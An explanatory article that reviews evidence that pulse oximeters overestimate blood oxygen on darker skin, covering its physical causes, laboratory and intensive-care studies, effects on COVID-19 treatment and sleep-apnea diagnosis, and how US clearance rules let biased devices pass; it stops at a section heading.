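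Other causes may add to the error. *Monte Carlo simulation of the effect of melanin concentration on light–tissue interactions* (Al-Halawani, Qassem and Kyriacou, 2024) found different curves for light, moderate and dark skin, even though its simulation left out the width of the LED's band. Narayana Swamy and colleagues could also make a device read too high by letting some light leak straight from the lamp to the sensor, which may also happen when a clip fits a finger badly.

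The most direct evidence for the LED explanation comes from a pilot study in people. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* (2025) found a pigment-related bias in LED oximeters but none evident in a laser oximeter. A larger study could still find a small bias in the laser oximeter.

### One curve for everyone

Most of this process involves no machine learning, as the device applies a fixed formula or table. But fitting the calibration curve resembles training a detector, because a group that is rare among the volunteers has little influence on the fit. Benner and colleagues estimate that about 85 percent of the volunteers in the usual calibration for the US market are light-skinned. Bickler and Tremper say the share was probably close to 100 percent in the early years.

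Suppose that at the same R, true saturation is 2 points lower in darker-skinned people than in lighter-skinned people. A single curve has to give both groups the same reading, which will fall between their true values.

| Darker-skinned share of volunteers | Error on lighter skin | Error on darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +2.0 points |
| 15% | −0.3 points | +1.7 points |
| 50% | −1.0 point | +1.0 point |
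| 100% | −2.0 points | 0 |

As with the one-template detector, no mix suits both groups. But a more flexible model wouldn't help an oximeter that receives only R, because a darker-skinned person with less oxygen and a lighter-skinned person with more can produce exactly the same R. Chen and colleagues would call the resulting error noise, which more data of the same kind can't remove.

The problem therefore only partly resembles a gap in training data. Recruiting more darker-skinned volunteers would show a manufacturer how large the error is, and would shift some of it to lighter-skinned patients, causing false alarms instead of missed cases of low oxygen. Removing the error requires a better measurement. Blaney and Fantini favor lasers, but also mention narrower-band LEDs, additional wavelengths, and a separate calibration curve for each skin tone. Using separate curves would require the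 device or a nurse to assess the patient's skin first.

Benner and colleagues estimate that single-wavelength light would reduce *occult hypoxemia*, which they define as an SaO2 below 88 percent when the oximeter reads 92 percent or more, by 83 percent in Black patients and 65 percent in white patients. A reduction is plausible, but the estimate of its size is close to guesswork. They took average errors for Black and white patients from hospital studies, took average melanin levels from a different study, and extended a straight line through those two points to zero melanin. To do this, they had to assume that melanin causes the whole difference in error between the two groups, which may also differ in illness and circulation.

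### Laboratory studies from 1990 to 2007

Before oximeters, doctors checked for low oxygen by looking for a blue tinge in the skin. In 1940s experiments that Bickler and Tremper describe, doctors couldn't reliably see the tinge until the volunteers' oxygen saturation fell below 80 percent. Those volunteers were all white, and the tinge is harder to see on darker skin. An oximeter that reads 2 points too high is still much better than looking for the tinge.

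Researchers reported the error soon after hospitals began using pulse oximeters routinely. Narayana Swamy and colleagues list a 1990 study of ventilated patients by Jubran and Tobin among the early studies that found overestimation. *Reliability of noninvasive oximetry in black subjects during exercise and hypoxia* (1991) tested ear oximeters in a laboratory on 33 young Black men, who pedaled exercise bikes while breathing air that imitated different altitudes. At a simulated 4,000 meters, where average SaO2 was between 75 and 84 percent, the Biox IIA read 9.8 points too high and a Hewlett-Packard device read 4.8 points too low. Both devices erred in the same direction on white people but by less, so dark skin seemed to enlarge the error each device already had.

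Other early studies found no effect. According to the 2024 review *Effect of skin tone on the accuracy of the estimation*, two of them compared SpO2 and SaO2 by correlation, which measures whether two numbers rise and fall together. A device that always reads 3 points too high correlates perfectly with the true values, so this method can miss a consistent overestimate. The review rated 28 of its 44 studies at high risk of bias, often because of how they selected participants or the delay between the reading and the blood sample.

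Bickler, Feiner and Severinghaus (2005), in *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation*, tested three finger oximeters on 11 people with dark skin and 10 with light skin. They noted that large earlier studies had found no significant pigment-related error at normal saturation, so they looked at low saturation. They lowered participants' oxygen in steps, holding each level steady for two to three minutes. When arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was between 60 and 70 percent, the devices read 3.56 points too high on dark skin and 0.37 points too high on light skin.

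In that range, the gap was 2.35 points for the Nonin, 3.38 for the Novametrix and 4.30 for the Nellcor. The Nonin's gap was significant only below 70 percent saturation and the Novametrix's only below 90, while the Nellcor's was significant at every level.

Few patients have a saturation of 65 percent, but the study also found that the gap grew roughly in proportion to the loss of oxygen. A gap of 3.2 points at 65 percent, which is 35 points below full saturation, would then be about 0.9 points at 90 percent, which is 10 points below. That agrees well with later laboratory tests cited by Bickler and Tremper, in which oximeters on sale from 2017 to 2020 still read 1 to 2 points too high near 90 percent on darker skin.

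The same three researchers then tested 36 people with a range of skin tones in *Dark skin decreases the accuracy of pulse oximeters at low oxygen saturation* (2007), comparing reusable clips with disposable adhesive sensors on three brands of oximeter. Dark skin again raised the readings at low saturation, and more so with adhesive sensors. Across all volunteers, a Masimo oximeter read an average of 2.61 points too high with a clip but 1.58 points too low with an adhesive sensor at saturations of 70 to 80 percent. Readings from different instruments differed by up to 10 points on dark-skinned volunteers at low saturation.

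### Five home oximeters in intensive care

During the covid pandemic, England's National Health Service gave patients fingertip oximeters to watch for falling oxygen at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94 or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92 or lower. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five of these oximeter models in the EXAKT study, reported in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*.

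The researchers recruited 903 adults on ventilators in 24 English intensive care units, and deliberately included many with darker skin. Just before a routine arterial blood test, staff clipped two of the five oximeter models to fingers on the same hand and recorded the readings. Over two years, this produced 5,656 blood samples and 11,018 pairs of SpO2 and SaO2 measurements.

Many earlier studies had used race or a color chart to represent skin tone. EXAKT used a handheld instrument that measures the light reflected from the back of the hand. From its values for lightness (L\*) and yellowness (b\*), the researchers calculated the *individual typology angle*,

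ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) / b\*), in degrees.

Lower values mean darker skin. The main comparison is between a typical patient with dark skin (−44°) and one with light skin (46°). The figures for each are estimates from a statistical model fitted to all the patients.

At the same SaO2, all five models read higher on darker skin, by 0.6 to 1.5 points on average. The effect was much larger on misses, meaning readings above 94 percent when SaO2 was 92 percent or lower.

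| Result across the five models | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest miss rate | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| Highest miss rate | 26.9% | 62.2% |

Depending on the model, the miss rate was 5.3 to 35.3 percentage points higher on darker skin than on lighter skin, and 2.3 to 7.1 times as high. With the worst model, a patient with dark skin and an SaO2 of 92% or lower who followed the home guidance would get a falsely reassuring reading more than half the time.

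The oximeter model mattered as much as skin tone. The lowest miss rate on darker skin was 7.6 percent, well below the highest on lighter skin, 26.9 percent. But the models with fewer misses tended to read low on everyone, so they also gave more false alarms.

False alarms became less common as skin got darker. All five oximeter models read too low at high saturations, so a small upward shift made those readings more accurate for darker-skinned patients. Martin and colleagues therefore reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on darker skin. But in a device meant to warn of low oxygen, better accuracy at healthy levels does little to make up for missing dangerous ones. The models also tended to be worse at separating low from acceptable saturation on darker skin, whatever the threshold.

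Only 891 of the blood samples had an SaO2 of 92 percent or lower, and 95 of those were below 88 percent. The estimates for severely low oxygen are therefore imprecise, although they point in the same direction.

### How a small shift produces a large gap

An invented oximeter explains how a shift of 1.5 points can have such a large effect. The patient's true saturation is 92 percent and the alarm sounds at 94 or below. Readings vary around their average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds fall within 2 points of the average. The miss rate is the share of readings above 94:

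miss rate = 1 − Φ((alarm limit − true value − bias) / spread),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations.

With no bias, readings center on 92 and the limit is one standard deviation higher, so 16 percent of readings are misses. With a bias of +1.5, readings center on 93.5, a quarter of a standard deviation below the limit, and 40 percent are misses. The shift is smaller than the ordinary variation between readings, but it moves many more of them across the limit.

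| True saturation | Type of error | No bias | Bias of +1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | Miss | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | Miss | 2% | 11% |
| 92% | Miss | 16% | 40% |
| 96% | False alarm | 16% | 4% |

The last row has the same pattern as EXAKT's false alarms. The gap in misses is widest just under the alarm limit, where most low values lie. In EXAKT, 796 of the 891 low samples were between 88 and 92 percent. The table probably makes the first two rows look too good, because real oximeters tend to read higher relative to the true value as saturation falls.

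Raising the alarm limit to 95.5 percent for everyone would cut missed alarms at a true saturation of 92 percent to 16 percent of readings with the bias and 4 percent without it. But an unbiased oximeter would then sound a false alarm for 40 percent of readings at a true saturation of 96 percent, and nurses who hear that many false alarms may stop responding to them.

The usual summary of an oximeter's accuracy barely registers the shift. Manufacturers report the *accuracy root mean square*, or A<sub>rms</sub>, the typical size of the error over all paired readings:

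A<sub>rms</sub> = √(bias² + spread²).

A bias of 1.5 raises the invented oximeter's A<sub>rms</sub> from 2.0 to 2.5, while its miss rate rises from 16 to 40 percent. EXAKT found no consistent change in A<sub>rms</sub> with skin tone because the spread dominated the figure, and because the upward shift reduced errors at high saturation while increasing them at low saturation.

A wider spread of readings can also lead to missed cases of low oxygen. Benner and colleagues used pooled hospital results in which the average error was 1.16 points for Black patients, with a spread of 4.48, and 0.44 points for white patients, with a spread of 3.80. They calculated that when the oximeter reads 94, the true saturation is below 88 for 14 percent of Black patients and 7 percent of white patients. The higher average error and the wider spread contribute about equally to this gap. By the same formula, the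 higher error alone would raise the white patients' figure from 7 to about 10 percent, and the wider spread alone would raise it to about 11. It isn't clear that pigment causes the extra spread, because Bickler and colleagues found no wider spread on dark skin in healthy volunteers. Illness, or delays between the reading and the blood sample, could also cause it.

### Two studies in which oximeters read low

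Not every hospital study finds that oximeters read too high on average. EquiOx compared 1,760 readings with simultaneous blood samples from 631 intensive care patients in San Francisco. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Evaluating Pulse Oximeter Bias Across a Range of Skin Pigment*, the median reading was 1.7 points too low overall and too low in every skin tone group. Abella (2025) reports in *Skin pigmentation affects pulse oximeter performance* that, after statistical adjustment, the bias was −1.6 points for dark skin, −1.8 for medium and −2.2 for light.

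The difference between dark and light skin in this study was about half a point, in the same direction as in EXAKT and close to the lower end of its range. The two studies differ mainly in how high the readings were overall. An oximeter that reads low on everyone misses fewer people with low oxygen, because even a reading shifted upward by half a point is more likely to fall below the alarm limit.

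Individual readings can be unsafe even when the average error is low. In EquiOx, one in five readings was too high, and these were more common in patients with dark skin, poor circulation or low oxygen. The root-mean-square error (A<sub>rms</sub>) was 3.9 points. Carolyn Hendrickson, the study's first author, said in the American College of Cardiology's *EquiOx* that oximeter readings are much less certain in critically ill patients than in the healthy volunteers used in validation studies. Only 14 percent of the patients had dark skin, and Hendrickson called for more readings at low saturation.

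The oximeter manufacturer Masimo has its own study, INSPIRE, at the Medical University of South Carolina. Sleep Review reported early results from 49 intensive care patients and 80 pairs of readings. A<sub>rms</sub> was 1.47 points, much lower than in EquiOx, and there were no cases of occult hypoxemia. The median bias was −0.2 points for dark skin and −0.9 for light skin. The researchers called this 0.7-point difference statistically but not clinically significant.

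Masimo emphasized in its announcement that the device performed accurately on all skin tones, but the difference between the two groups in INSPIRE is similar in size to those in EXAKT and EquiOx and has the same direction. Unlike in those studies, though, this oximeter read slightly low on both groups and with little scatter, so a shift of 0.7 points should cause few missed cases of low oxygen. If that holds up, it is an advantage for patients.

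The sample is too small to show that it does. Nearly half the pairs came from patients at risk of occult hypoxemia, according to Respiratory Therapy. With about 40 such readings, the true rate of occult hypoxemia could be as high as 7 percent even though the study found no cases. Andrew Goodwin, who leads the study, called the results "not yet definitive" in Masimo's announcement. The plan was for 502 patients, but a May 2026 registry entry, reproduced in Tundra Space's *Investigation of Skin Pigmentation Effect on Performance of Masimo Pulse Oximetry (INSPIRE)*, gives a target of 152 and lists the trial as still recruiting.

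### Cold hands and weak pulses

An oximeter needs a pulse in the finger. Low blood pressure, cold, or drugs that narrow the blood vessels can reduce blood flow to the fingers, a condition doctors call poor perfusion. This shrinks the pulsing part of the signal, which is already tiny. Melanin also reduces the total light that reaches the sensor, so the signal is weaker on darker skin.

*Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry* (2023) measured the combined effect of poor perfusion and darker skin. The researchers lowered the blood oxygen of 146 healthy volunteers and tested two common hospital oximeters. They counted a miss when the device read 92 to 96 percent while arterial oxygen saturation (SaO2) was below 88 percent. When perfusion was poor, the miss rate was 1.1 percent on light skin, 8.2 percent on medium skin and 21.1 percent on dark skin.

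JournalFeed's *Pulse Oximetry's Color Bias* reports that on dark skin with poor perfusion, the Masimo Radical 7 missed 30.2 percent of cases and the Nellcor N-595 missed 7.9 percent. These findings are hard to reconcile with the favorable early results from INSPIRE, which also included patients with poor perfusion. The studies may have used different Masimo sensors. The early INSPIRE results also come from few readings, so the full results will be a better test.

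Weak light alone probably isn't the reason. When Narayana Swamy and colleagues dimmed both colors of light equally in a bench test, the devices gave steady readings or none at all, not high ones. But their filters dimmed the pulsing and steady parts of the signal together, so the test didn't reproduce poor perfusion, which shrinks only the pulsing part.

Martin and colleagues warn that EXAKT could have exaggerated the effect of skin tone compared with home use, because its patients were on ventilators and many may have had poor circulation in their fingers. The laboratory studies found the same upward shift in readings in healthy volunteers, so warm hands and a strong pulse won't remove it. But the miss-rate gap for a typical home user may be smaller than 35 points, even with the worst of the five models.

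## Did oximeter errors change the care patients received?

In hospital records, patients with oximeter errors tended to get COVID-19 treatment later and to receive less supplemental oxygen. Black patients had more of these errors than white patients. In the best measurement of the treatment delay, the median was under an hour. Patients also died more often when the oximeter missed their low oxygen, but no study has shown that the missed readings caused these deaths.

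### The 2020 letter

In a letter published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in late 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings from hospital records with arterial blood tests taken within 10 minutes of each reading. Their data covered 1,609 patients on supplemental oxygen at the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020 and 8,392 intensive care patients at 178 hospitals in 2014 and 2015. They defined occult hypoxemia as a true saturation below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent.

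| Readings of 92 to 96 percent | Occult hypoxemia, Black patients | Occult hypoxemia, white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

These figures are shares of the reassuring readings, not miss rates, so they would be higher in any group where low oxygen is more common, even if the oximeter worked equally well on everyone. But Sjoding and colleagues also calculated how often the oximeter gives a lower reading to a randomly chosen low-oxygen sample than to a normal one. At Michigan it did so 84 percent of the time for Black patients and 89 percent for white patients, so it was also worse at distinguishing low oxygen from normal oxygen in Black patients.

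Earlier laboratory studies had tested a few dozen healthy volunteers at most and found the largest errors at saturations that few patients reach. The letter reported errors in thousands of patients, at readings that hospital staff treat as safe. At the time, covid wards were using those readings to decide whom to admit and treat. Carolyn Hendrickson, who led the EquiOx study, said in Healio's *Accurate pulse oximetry ‘challenging’ in critically ill patients; skin pigmentation a factor* (2025) that the letter prompted more research in two years than had been done in the previous two decades.

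That research found a smaller gap than the letter's threefold difference. Parr, Beech and colleagues (2024), in *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, pooled 15 studies with 207,464 hospital patients. Occult hypoxemia was 1.67 times as common among Black patients as among white patients, and 2.31 times as common when counted by reading. *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* found occult hypoxemia in 9.6 percent of readings from Black children and 5.8 percent of readings from white children.

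Checking an oximeter against a blood test once doesn't solve the problem. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found that in veterans' hospitals, after an oximeter reading agreed with a blood test, later normal readings were fairly reliable for white patients but less so for Black patients.

### Later treatment for COVID-19

Hospitals used a saturation of about 94 percent as the cutoff for giving covid patients drugs such as dexamethasone and remdesivir. An oximeter that read 95 when the true saturation was 93 could therefore delay treatment.

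Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Racial and Ethnic Discrepancy in Pulse Oximetry and Delayed Identification of Treatment*, estimated this delay at five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins system. They used paired readings from 1,216 patients to model how much the oximeter reading differed from the true value in each racial and ethnic group. They then applied the model to other patients and identified 1,903 whose true saturation had probably fallen to 94% or below before the oximeter showed it or anyone started oxygen.

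At any given moment, the hospitals were 29 percent less likely to recognize eligibility in Black patients in this group than in white patients, and 23 percent less likely in Hispanic patients. They never recognized it in 451 patients, 247 of them Black. Among the rest, Black patients waited a median of one hour longer than white patients to be recognized as eligible.

Part of this result follows from the method. Fawzy and colleagues assumed in their model that a Black patient's true saturation is about 1.2 points lower than a white patient's at the same reading, so Black patients in the model fall below the cutoff earlier, while the oximeter still reads above it. They also counted eligibility as recognized when the reading fell to 94 or oxygen treatment began, not when a patient received a drug. The hours of delay are therefore calculated from a measured error, and the study doesn't show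 that doctors acted later.

*Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximeter Device Inaccuracy and Estimated Clinical Impact* (2023) gives a longer modeled estimate, based on records from Sutter Health, a hospital network in Northern California. It found that the errors could have delayed Black patients' covid treatment by 4.5 hours, according to UCSF's *Pulse oximeters don't work as well on darker skin*.

The Johns Hopkins researchers then measured actual treatment times in *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* (Fawzy, Wu and colleagues, 2023), using records from 186 hospitals run by HCA Healthcare. Among patients whose first blood test showed a saturation below 94 percent, they compared those whose oximeter had also read below 94 with those whose oximeter had read 94 or more. The odds that the oximeter missed a patient's need for treatment were 46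 percent higher for Black patients than for white patients. The table gives the median time until patients received remdesivir or dexamethasone.

| Patients | Oximeter showed low oxygen | Oximeter missed it |
|---|---|---|
| All | 6.5 hours | 7.3 hours |
| Black | 7.4 hours | 9.5 hours |
| Hispanic | 5.0 hours | 6.4 hours |
| White | 7.2 hours | 7.1 hours |

Oximeter errors seem to have delayed treatment for Black and Hispanic patients but not for white patients, though the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. If the differences are real, the oximeter can't be the whole explanation, because it made the same error on the white patients.

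Everyone in this comparison had an arterial blood test, which showed doctors the true saturation. People who never had the test probably had the longest delays, but the study couldn't include them.

Patients with a missed reading also had 2.4 times the odds of returning to the hospital within 30 days. Few patients in either group came back, and Fawzy and colleagues say it is unclear whether getting treatment later caused the higher odds.

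### Less supplemental oxygen

Nurses raise or lower a patient's oxygen supply to keep the oximeter reading within a target range. If the oximeter overestimates the patient's oxygen level, they will tend to give too little oxygen.

Physician's Weekly (2022) describes a study by Gottlieb and colleagues of 3,069 patients who spent at least 12 hours in intensive care before needing advanced breathing support. All were treated at one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. Asian, Black and Hispanic patients had higher average oximeter readings than white patients and received less oxygen. Ganga, in *Health Care Disparities*, reports that race no longer predicted how much oxygen patients received once the researchers accounted for the gap between each patient's average oximeter reading and the average oxygen level measured in their blood samples.

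The adjustment has two weaknesses, so the evidence that the oximeter caused the difference is not as strong as it looks. 2 Minute Medicine's *Racial and ethnic discrepancies in pulse oximetry performance* points out that the oximeter readings and blood results weren't matched in time. The gap between them may also result partly from the treatment. Martin and colleagues found that oximeters tend to read high when saturation is low and low when it is high. A patient who gets too little oxygen for any reason will therefore tend to have a larger gap, and adjusting for the gap could hide a difference in care that had another cause.

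Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, tried to isolate the oximeter's role. They looked at mechanical ventilation in 4,897 admissions to the same Boston hospital and 37,222 admissions to hospitals across the United States. For each group of hospital records they estimated

effect = (average outcome for Black patients) − (average outcome if their oxygen measurements had been like those of comparable white patients).

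Other measurements, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, stayed as they would be for Black patients. The share of patients who went on a ventilator barely changed, falling by 0.2 percentage points nationally and 0.5 in Boston. Ventilation lasted 2.3 hours longer nationally and 7.4 hours longer in Boston. The researchers also found that leaving out the other measurements, as they say Gottlieb and colleagues did, could exaggerate the oximeter's effect or reverse its direction.

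The two studies are compatible because they examine different decisions. A nurse can adjust oxygen from the oximeter reading alone, but a doctor deciding on a ventilator also considers how hard the patient is breathing and whether they are alert. The result for ventilation time is harder to interpret. Late treatment could leave patients sicker and on the ventilator for longer, but some of the effect may come from real differences in patients' oxygen, because the "oxygen measurements" in the calculation include the true saturation as well as the oximeter's error.

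### Organ failure and deaths

Wong, Charpignon and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of Discrepancies Between Pulse Oximetry and Arterial Oxygen Saturation Measurements*, studied the first arterial blood test from 87,971 hospital stays. They counted low oxygen as hidden if the true saturation was below 88 percent but the oximeter read 88 percent or more. Hidden low oxygen affected 6.9 percent of Black patients and 4.9 percent of white patients.

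| Patients | Died in hospital, hidden low oxygen | Died in hospital, no low oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20.6% | 14.7% |
| White | 26.1% | 15.0% |

Patients with hidden low oxygen also had worse organ function a day later. Both differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and organ function at the time of the test.

But the comparison group had normal oxygen. Low oxygen is a sign of serious illness whether or not an oximeter detects it, so the table can't separate the harm of having low oxygen from the harm of having it missed. The patients with hidden low oxygen also had more lactate in their blood before the test, which suggests they were already sicker. Poor circulation could both raise a patient's risk of death and make the oximeter misread. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that illness may have caused the hidden low oxygen instead of resulting from it.

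The HCA study made a better comparison, between patients whose low oxygen the oximeter detected and patients whose low oxygen it missed. It found no increase in deaths among the missed cases. Their odds of death were an estimated 16 percent lower, with a margin of error from 29 percent lower to 1 percent higher. This comparison is imperfect in the other direction and could understate the harm of missing low oxygen, because patients whose oximeter also read low probably had lower true saturation on average.

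Even if hidden low oxygen caused all the extra deaths in the table, the racial gap in oximeter errors would explain only a few of them. Hidden low oxygen was 2 percentage points more common in Black patients, and Black patients who had it were 5.9 percentage points more likely to die. Multiplying the two gives about one extra death for every 1,000 Black patients tested. This estimate leaves out errors after the first test and patients who had no blood test.

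### Breathing events during sleep

In sleep clinics, an oximeter error can change a diagnosis. Under one common rule, a partial loss of airflow counts as a breathing event only if the oximeter shows a fall in oxygen saturation of at least 4 percentage points. Medicare and many other US insurers use only this rule, according to *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis* (Subramanian, Miner and colleagues, 2025).

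In a Mass General Brigham study published in the *American Journal of Respiratory and Critical Care Medicine* in November 2026, Azarbarzin and colleagues applied the 4-point rule to two large groups of research participants. The share of airflow events that met the rule was 21 percent lower in Black than in white participants in one group and 20 percent lower in the other, according to Healthcare in Europe. Counting a fifth fewer events would lower a person's rate from 18 an hour to about 14, below the usual cutoff of 15 for moderate sleep apnea.

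To cause this gap, the error has to grow as oxygen falls. If an oximeter always reads 2 points too high, a fall from 96 to 92 appears as a fall from 98 to 94, which still counts. In the laboratory studies by Bickler and colleagues, the gap between readings on dark and light skin grew by roughly 0.09 points for each point of oxygen lost. At that rate, a true fall of 4.3 points would appear as 3.9 on darker skin, and only falls of about 4.4 points or more would count.

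The share of events this excludes depends on how common small falls are. It is 18 percent, nearly the whole gap, if events become half as common with every extra 1.4 points of depth, but only about 9 percent if they become half as common with every extra 3 points. Oximeter error could explain much of the difference, but perhaps not all.

Azarbarzin and colleagues also scored severity by how much the heart rate changed during each breathing event, and found no comparable racial difference. In Black participants, this score was associated with later cardiovascular events or death, while the oxygen-based scores were not. That suggests the oxygen rule excluded breathing events that mattered to health. But heart rate doesn't measure blood oxygen, so oxygen may still have fallen less in some Black participants, and finding out would require arterial blood samples taken during sleep.

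Subramanian and colleagues expected that using the 4-point rule instead of a looser 3-point rule would affect diagnosis differently by race, but they found that it didn't. Both rules use the same oximeter, though, so an error could affect both.

### Race as a stand-in for skin color

Hospital records contain patients' race but almost never their skin tone, so nearly all the treatment studies use race. This can distort the results in either direction. The range of skin tones within each group makes the effect of pigment look smaller. But race is also associated with differences in illness, hospitals and the equipment those hospitals buy, any of which could look like an effect of pigment. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* criticizes Sjoding and colleagues, among others, for pooling oximeters from many manufacturers.

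Studies that measured skin tone directly have answered part of this objection. EXAKT and EquiOx both found that oximeters read higher on darker skin at the same true saturation. *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) analyzed OpenOximetry, a collection of oximeter data with skin tone labels. In 6.6 percent of observations on light skin, 6.2 percent on medium skin and 18.9 percent on dark skin, the oximeter read 90 or more when the true saturation was below 90. If only dark skin has a raised risk, a racial category that mixes medium and dark skin will understate that risk.

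Skin pigment may not fully explain the racial differences in oximeter error. Healio reports that in EquiOx, the adjusted error was 1 point higher for both Black and Asian patients than for white patients. The difference between dark and light skin in the study was only about 0.6 points. If pigment were the only cause, Asian patients should have had a smaller error than Black patients, because their skin is lighter on average.

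The delay between the two measurements is a weaker objection. A patient's oxygen can change in 10 minutes, which makes some accurate readings look wrong. But this would create a racial gap only if one group had longer delays or less stable oxygen. In the study of hospitalized children, the median delay was 4 minutes for both Black and white patients. EXAKT and EquiOx had almost no delay and still found a difference.

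Unequal testing is harder to rule out. Wong and colleagues found that white patients had an arterial blood test in 5.6 percent of hospital stays and Black patients in 2.8 percent. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were sicker, the tested patients would have more occult hypoxemia than Black patients in general, and the gap would look too large. The records would also omit cases in Black patients who should have been tested but weren't.

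The studies that measured skin tone can't show whether oximeter errors changed care, because they recorded errors in readings and not what doctors did next. The evidence on treatment still depends on recorded race, and a delay in treatment could come from the oximeter, from crowded hospitals or from doctors taking some patients' symptoms less seriously. *Differential pulse oximetry readings between ethnic groups and delayed transfer* notes that harm to an individual patient is hard to trace to one reading because so many factors affect care. Hospitals could test whether the errors affect treatment by randomly assigning wards to ordinary or more accurate oximeters and comparing the treatment gaps in the two groups.

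### One reading, many decisions

An error of 1 or 2 points matters most when a decision depends on whether the reading falls above or below a cutoff. Sjoding, quoted in University of Michigan's *Racially biased oxygen readings could be putting patients at risk*, gives the example of people with emphysema, who can qualify for oxygen at home if their saturation is below 88 percent. Someone with a true saturation of 87 percent and a reading of 89 percent would not qualify.

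An oximeter error can also change a patient's severity score. British hospitals use the National Early Warning Score, which adds up points for abnormal vital signs. A saturation of 92% or 93% earns 2 points, and 94% or 95% earns 1. A patient with 3 points from other signs and a true saturation of 93% should score 5, the threshold for an urgent review. If the oximeter reads 94%, the patient would score 4 and fall below that threshold.

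The same score adds 2 points if the patient is receiving oxygen. A patient who doesn't get oxygen because the oximeter read too high therefore loses those points as well, even though they are based on a treatment record that looks independent of the oximeter. In *A requirement for the use of supplementary oxygen*, Crooks, West and colleagues (2024) raise a similar concern about guidelines that offer a treatment only to patients already on oxygen.

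In Wong and colleagues' data, the risk of hidden low oxygen was 5 percent at a reading of 94 for white patients and 97 for Black patients. Doctors could use a higher cutoff for Black patients, but they would then give unnecessary oxygen to many whose readings were correct. Subtracting a fixed amount from Black patients' readings would correct the average error, but the errors would still vary more than those for white patients. *Racial Disparities in Pulse Oximetry Cannot Be Fixed With Race-Based Correction* (2022) concludes that no method of detecting low oxygen from these readings can work equally well for both groups, whether or not it uses race.

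Software can also learn the error if its developers treat oximeter readings as the truth. *Contactless Oxygen Monitoring with Gated Transformer* (2022) describes a neural network that estimates blood oxygen from a person's breathing, with oximeter readings as the reference. The oximeters read higher on average for Black people than for white people, while the network's estimates for the two groups were closer together. The developers take this as a sign that the network corrects or reduces the bias. But a network with no information about skin tone tends to learn the average error across its training data, so its estimates could be similar for both groups and too high for both. If it gave a Black patient a lower, correct estimate, a test against the oximeter would count that as a mistake.

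## Why did regulators clear these oximeters, and what do the rules ask now?

Biased oximeters reached the US market because the approval process never required manufacturers to compare errors on darker and lighter skin. A manufacturer had to show only that its device resembled an older one and that its typical error was small across everyone tested. In January 2025 the US device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), proposed a direct test for the difference between skin tones, but it hasn't finalized it. The international standard for oximeters has required manufacturers to measure this difference since April 2026.

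### Equivalence to an older device

Most oximeters reach the US market through the FDA's *510(k) clearance*. The manufacturer must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, a device already legally on sale. The application compares the two devices' intended use, light sources, algorithms and accuracy. After clearance, the new device can serve as the predicate for a later one.

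An error can pass down this chain. If the predicate reads 2 points too high on darker skin, a new oximeter with the same error counts as equivalent to it. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *An Overdue Fix*, this is how the racial bias of 1980s oximeters persisted in devices on sale today.

Equivalence only partly explains the clearances, because manufacturers also had to test their oximeters on people. Those tests could have exposed the error, but they included too few people, and the error had little effect on whether a device passed.

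### How a biased oximeter passes

The test works much like calibration. Staff lower healthy volunteers' oxygen saturation in steps. At each step, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*, they wait for 30 to 60 seconds of stable readings, draw arterial blood, and draw a second sample 30 seconds later. They compare each sample with the oximeter's reading at that moment.

The FDA's current guidance, from 2013, lets a manufacturer run this test on as few as ten healthy adults, with 200 pairs of readings in total. The limit on the typical error, A<sub>rms</sub>, is 3 percent for most finger sensors and 3.5 percent for ear clips and sensors that measure reflected light. A<sub>rms</sub> is calculated from the pooled readings of everyone in the study.

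An invented oximeter shows how much a pooled limit can hide. Its readings are correct on average for lighter-skinned people and too high by *b* points for darker-skinned people, with a spread of 2 points in both groups. If two of the ten volunteers have dark skin and everyone contributes the same number of readings,

A<sub>rms</sub> = √(2² + 0.2 × *b*²).

| Average error on darker skin | A<sub>rms</sub> for all ten volunteers | Result under a 3% limit |
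|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | Pass |
| +2 points | 2.2% | Pass |
| +4 points | 2.7% | Pass |
| +5 points | 3.0% | On the limit |

An oximeter could give a dark-skinned patient an average reading of 92 percent when the true saturation is 88 percent, an error of 4 points, and still pass.

The 200 readings also include repeated measurements of the same people. Forty come from the two dark-skinned volunteers, so if the oximeter happens to work well on both, the test won't show that it reads too high on most other people with dark skin.

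The volunteers are healthy, and manufacturers commonly warm their hands to improve blood flow. Michael Lipnick, an anesthesiologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), and colleagues warn in a 2025 commentary in the medical journal *JAMA* (reproduced in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*) that warming makes oximeters look better than they are with patients, and may even hide differences between skin colors. Their concern is plausible because earlier laboratory tests found by far the most missed cases in people who had both dark skin and poor circulation, and warming the hands removes the poor circulation.

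Philip Bickler, who directs UCSF's Hypoxia Research Laboratory, says in KFF Health News' *FDA's Promised Guidance on Pulse Oximeters* that some manufacturers' data were "obtained under absolutely ideal conditions, nothing like a real-world performance". He compares the effect of poor circulation to static on an AM car radio. His laboratory doesn't warm hands in its own tests, which may be one reason its results are often worse than the manufacturers'.

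### The 2013 recommendation on skin color

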